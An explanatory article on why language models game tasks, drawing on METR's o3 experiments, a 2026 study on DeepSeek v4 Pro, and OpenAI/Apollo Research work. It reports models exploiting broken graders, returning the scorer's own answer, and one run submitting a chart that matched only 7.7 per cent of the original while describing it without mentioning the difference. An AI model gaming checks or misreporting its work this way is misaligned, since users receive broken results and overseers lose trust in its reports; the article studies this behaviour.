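A language model can usually state the purpose of its task. After o3 produced a plan to return the scoring software's own answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time.

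The exploits may be a crude habit left over from training. *Why do models task game*, a study from August 2026, tested this idea, mainly on DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one task, the model had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. The automatic check on the chart's appearance was broken, and the model could discover this.

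In one run, the model wrote early on that the output should stay the same, and it twice undid changes that altered it. It then submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7 per cent of the original output, and described it without mentioning the difference. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. But across the study's experiments, how often the model cut corners depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, which a fixed habit would not explain.

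Models may not always know they are cheating. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. Thaman found that models explicitly justified 72 per cent of exploits in their reasoning, often as legitimate ways to solve the problem. METR suggests that a model may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. A model that correctly describes the user's intention when asked may also not have considered that intention while working.

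Training can still lead a model to act against an intention it can describe. Rogero cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that gave o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, and did so more as training continued. METR points out that its own evaluations gave o3 no reward, so the model was probably repeating what had been rewarded in training. A clearer task description would not correct that, because training rewards the model for passing the tests whether or not it follows the description.
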